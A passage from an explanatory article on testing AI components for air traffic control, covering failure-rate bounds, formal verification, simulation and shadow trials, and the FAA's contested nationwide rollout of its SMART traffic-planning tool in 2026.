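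The result also holds only for conditions like those in the test. If severe storms make up 1% of the 30 million hours, the test includes 300,000 hours of storms and shows only that the failure rate in storms is below 10⁻⁵. The test provides no evidence about conditions that never occurred during it.

Silent failures make the failure count unreliable. If staff notice only one failure in ten, a clean record puts an upper bound only on the rate of noticeable failures, and the provider needs 300 million hours to bound the rate of all failures. If nobody checks the answers, a test could run for decades without a recorded failure.

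Testing works much better for frequent errors. If a landing-speed model is never more than 10 knots off in 300 test landings, the rate of errors that large is below 1% at 95% confidence. A busy airport could collect those landings in half a day, but they would all come from the same day's weather.

Providers can reduce the problem by ensuring that one wrong answer isn't enough to cause an accident. Suppose the component fails less than once in 1,000 hours, and a separate check misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 of those failures. The rate of undetected failures is then below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Demonstrating the first figure takes 3,000 hours, and demonstrating the second takes 30,000 artificial failures, all of which the check must catch. Both are feasible, but multiplying the two rates is valid only if the check doesn't share the component's weaknesses, such as being misled by a false position in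 the merged track.

### Proof, simulation and shadow operation

Formal verification can cover every input in a region without testing them one by one. It proves a statement of the form

for every x in R, f(x) is in S,

where R is a set of inputs and S is the set of acceptable outputs. For example, R could be every headwind from 0 to 40 knots for a given aircraft type, and S every landing speed from 105 to 165 knots.

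One method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a unit computes max(0, 2a − b), with a between 1 and 2 and b between 0 and 1. Its output then lies between 1 and 4. Repeating this for every unit gives limits on the network's output.

The limits can be much too wide, because the method loses track of how values depend on each other. If a is between 0 and 1, a − a is always 0, but subtracting the range from itself gives anything from −1 to 1. Exact methods avoid this by considering which units are on and which are off. A network with 20 units has about a million combinations, and one with 300 has about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Exact methods can rule out most of these without examining them, but large networks remain difficult.

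A proof that the predicted distance is never negative would have been valuable for the Zurich detector, because that property is easy to state. This kind of proof can't show that the predicted distance is correct, since nobody has a formula for what the wind and the pilots will do. A false position usually looks like an ordinary input and lies inside R, so the proof will cover it even though the prediction is wrong.

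Simulation can produce test hours quickly. A hundred computers that each run a sector at 1,000 times real speed would collect 30 million hours in 12.5 days. But the simulator may leave out situations that occur once in 10,000 hours. If the component fails dangerously in 1% of them, those situations alone give a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times the target, even if the component never failed in simulation.

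Simulating difficult encounters is usually more efficient than simulating quiet hours. Three million encounters without a failure would show a failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per encounter. If such encounters occur once every ten hours in real traffic, the hourly failure rate is below 10⁻⁷. The reliability of this hourly figure depends on how well the provider knows that frequency and on whether the simulated encounters resemble real ones.

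In shadow operation, the component runs on live data, but nobody acts on its output. This exposes it to late wind forecasts, duplicate callsigns and missing fields, which may not appear in a tidy data set. An airport with 600 landings a day would collect 219,000 predictions in a year and could check each one against the measured speed.

Testing a tool while hiding its advice from controllers can't show how they would respond to the advice or what would have happened if they had followed it. When a flow tool recommends a new route and the flight keeps its old one, nobody can measure the time the new route would have saved. The only way to find out is a limited trial in which controllers see the advice, and the provider has to decide beforehand what result would count as success.

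### How SMART spread to 22 centres

The FAA expanded its planning tool SMART to the whole country before the planned trial ended. In June 2026, it awarded a 12-year, $875 million contract to Air Space Intelligence, which had made similar software for airline dispatchers. SMART predicts congestion hours, days or weeks ahead. It is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*.

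The tool combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and the number of controllers on duty. According to Ryan, FAA specialists in Washington analyse the data and send suggestions to the command center in Warrenton, Virginia, which passes them to individual facilities, where managers decide whether to use them.

Limited use of SMART began on 21 September around Washington's three main airports. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said at the launch that the FAA would "slow roll" the tool and that travellers might not notice a difference by Christmas. The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said it had not been involved in designing, testing or introducing SMART and could not judge its effect on controllers, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026).

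On 9 October, more than two dozen House Democrats asked the FAA to pause the tool. They asked whether the FAA had completed a formal safety assessment, whether it had skipped any review to meet the launch date, and how accurate the models were in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage. They also asked which measures the FAA would use to judge whether the 90-day evaluation had succeeded. Four days later, most of the Democrats on the House transportation committee asked GAO to investigate, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC*.

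The FAA expanded SMART to all 22 en-route centres on 10 November, 50 days into the 90-day period. Ryan says the FAA's announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI* reports that on 24 November, 24 House Democrats objected to what they called the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system" and asked for the data behind it. They also cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would reply to the lawmakers.

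### The FAA's case and the critics' case

FAA administrator Bryan Bedford defended the expansion at a House hearing on 1 December. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*, he argued that the software runs separately from the systems in towers and en-route centres, and that controllers keep their authority over separation. He said the FAA had expanded it because airlines and others wanted to test routes outside the Washington area. A safety officer was working with the team.

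SMART's separation from controllers' systems is a strong point. Radar and radio should keep working if SMART crashes, and a facility can ignore suggestions it disagrees with. Some of the criticism also seems misdirected. The October request to GAO raised concerns that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information", but Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, describes it as predictive and not generative AI. A predictive tool can still make badly wrong forecasts, but it is less likely to invent information such as a runway closure.

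There is less evidence that SMART works. The FAA says it helped reroute 180 flights before the expansion, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. That is between three and four flights a day. The savings also depend on an estimate of how long the original routes would have taken. They measure the benefit of advice facilities accepted, and don't show how often the forecasts were wrong.

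Bedford also described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed and forced 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He said SMART's predictive weather data could have helped planners route flights around it. The FAA could test this claim by replaying the day using only the data available at the time, then replaying storms where the tool might have given bad advice.

Representative Hank Johnson asked Bedford which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand. Bedford mentioned the safety officer and the separation from controllers' systems, but named no specific benchmark. Davis reports that officials have said testing, training and assessments came before the expansion. Without published results or a stated standard, outsiders can't tell whether the tool passed. Rick Larsen, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the unions would be saying so if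 controllers' work were unchanged, but that they were saying the opposite.

The timing also weakened the trial. While SMART ran only around Washington, the FAA could compare delays there with delays elsewhere in the same week. It gave up most of that comparison by adding all 22 centres at once. Adding a few centres at a time would have preserved it.

By the failure-rate formula, 50 days could establish little about rare errors. Even if SMART ran around the clock in one region for all 1,200 hours and staff recorded no serious failure, the true rate could still plausibly be one failure every 400 hours, or about one every 17 days. That rate would be tolerable for a wasted reroute but far too high for an error that overloaded a sector.

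### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after the expansion, unstable radar and communications at 17 important facilities led the FAA to halt flights nationwide. An estimated 1.5 million passengers had flights cancelled, according to the lawmakers' November letter. The FAA ruled out SMART as the cause after the timing raised suspicions about it. Air Space Intelligence also said that neither SMART nor its integration with FAA systems was responsible, according to Boston 25 News' *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop*.

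The known sequence of events supports them. Bedford told the House that a technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, had tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. That was almost three weeks before SMART's expansion. When the contractor returned on 13 November, the main fibre-optic line had a fault that nobody had noticed. The technician forced the installation through, and a flood of signals on a backup copper line spread across the network, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

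The accounts differ on who or what was most to blame, but none of the explanations involves SMART. Bedford emphasised a bad installation on a faulty line. WPXI's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* reports that Duffy, at a Senate hearing on 2 December, blamed the contractor for misconfiguring the router. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the contractor had still not given the department its logs from the outage.

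Senator Maria Cantwell asked why this installation had failed after 68 others had gone smoothly. Part of the answer is that, by the failure-rate calculation, 68 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 4.3%, or about one in 23, if every installation carries the same risk. Those successes were reassuring about common problems, but they didn't show that the network could survive a rare one.

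### How a planning tool can still cause harm

SMART never instructs an aircraft, so a wrong forecast can't by itself bring two aircraft together. The most plausible danger is an overloaded sector. Suppose a sector can accept 45 flights an hour with two controllers and 30 with one. If one controller goes home ill and the staffing data still show two, the tool may recommend routes that send the sector 15 flights an hour too many. The remaining controller can refuse some of them, but others may already be close to the sector, and the extra work leaves less time to notice a conflict.

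If each of the about 200 data streams were wrong 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would be wrong 18% of the time. Most such errors, such as a single false aircraft position, would have little effect on a forecast, but an outdated storm map or staffing list could affect dozens of flights.

Human review reduces the risk, but adding reviewers probably helps less than one might expect. If specialists in Washington, the command center and the local facility each independently caught half of all bad recommendations, one in eight would get through. But if all three rely on the same forecast, they may all accept the same mistake, and up to half could get through. Local managers add most when they know something that isn't in the data, such as that a colleague has just gone home. They catch less if they come to rely on the tool or assume that earlier reviewers have already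 checked.

A shared forecast can also make errors larger. When centres plan separately, one may underestimate a storm while its neighbour overestimates it. If all 22 centres use the same forecast, they can all send traffic towards the same gap in the weather, which may then close.

An outage of SMART is less worrying. The FAA describes the tool as a layer that works alongside existing systems, so planners could return to their older methods if they still practise them. If airlines had built their schedules around the capacity the tool made possible, an outage would cause long delays but wouldn't necessarily be unsafe.

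The tool's role could also grow. The same contract covers Flow Management Data and Services, a replacement for the FAA's old traffic-flow system, which the FAA says command center managers will use to adjust schedules and trajectories. There is much less time to review advice about a flight already in the air than advice about tomorrow's departures, so in-flight advice would need its own trial.

In October, the lawmakers asked whether the FAA records each SMART recommendation and whether it also records if staff accepted or overrode it. If it does, engineers could compare every accepted recommendation with the number of aircraft that entered the affected sectors a few hours later. They could then find overloads that followed SMART's advice, even if nobody had reported a problem at the time.
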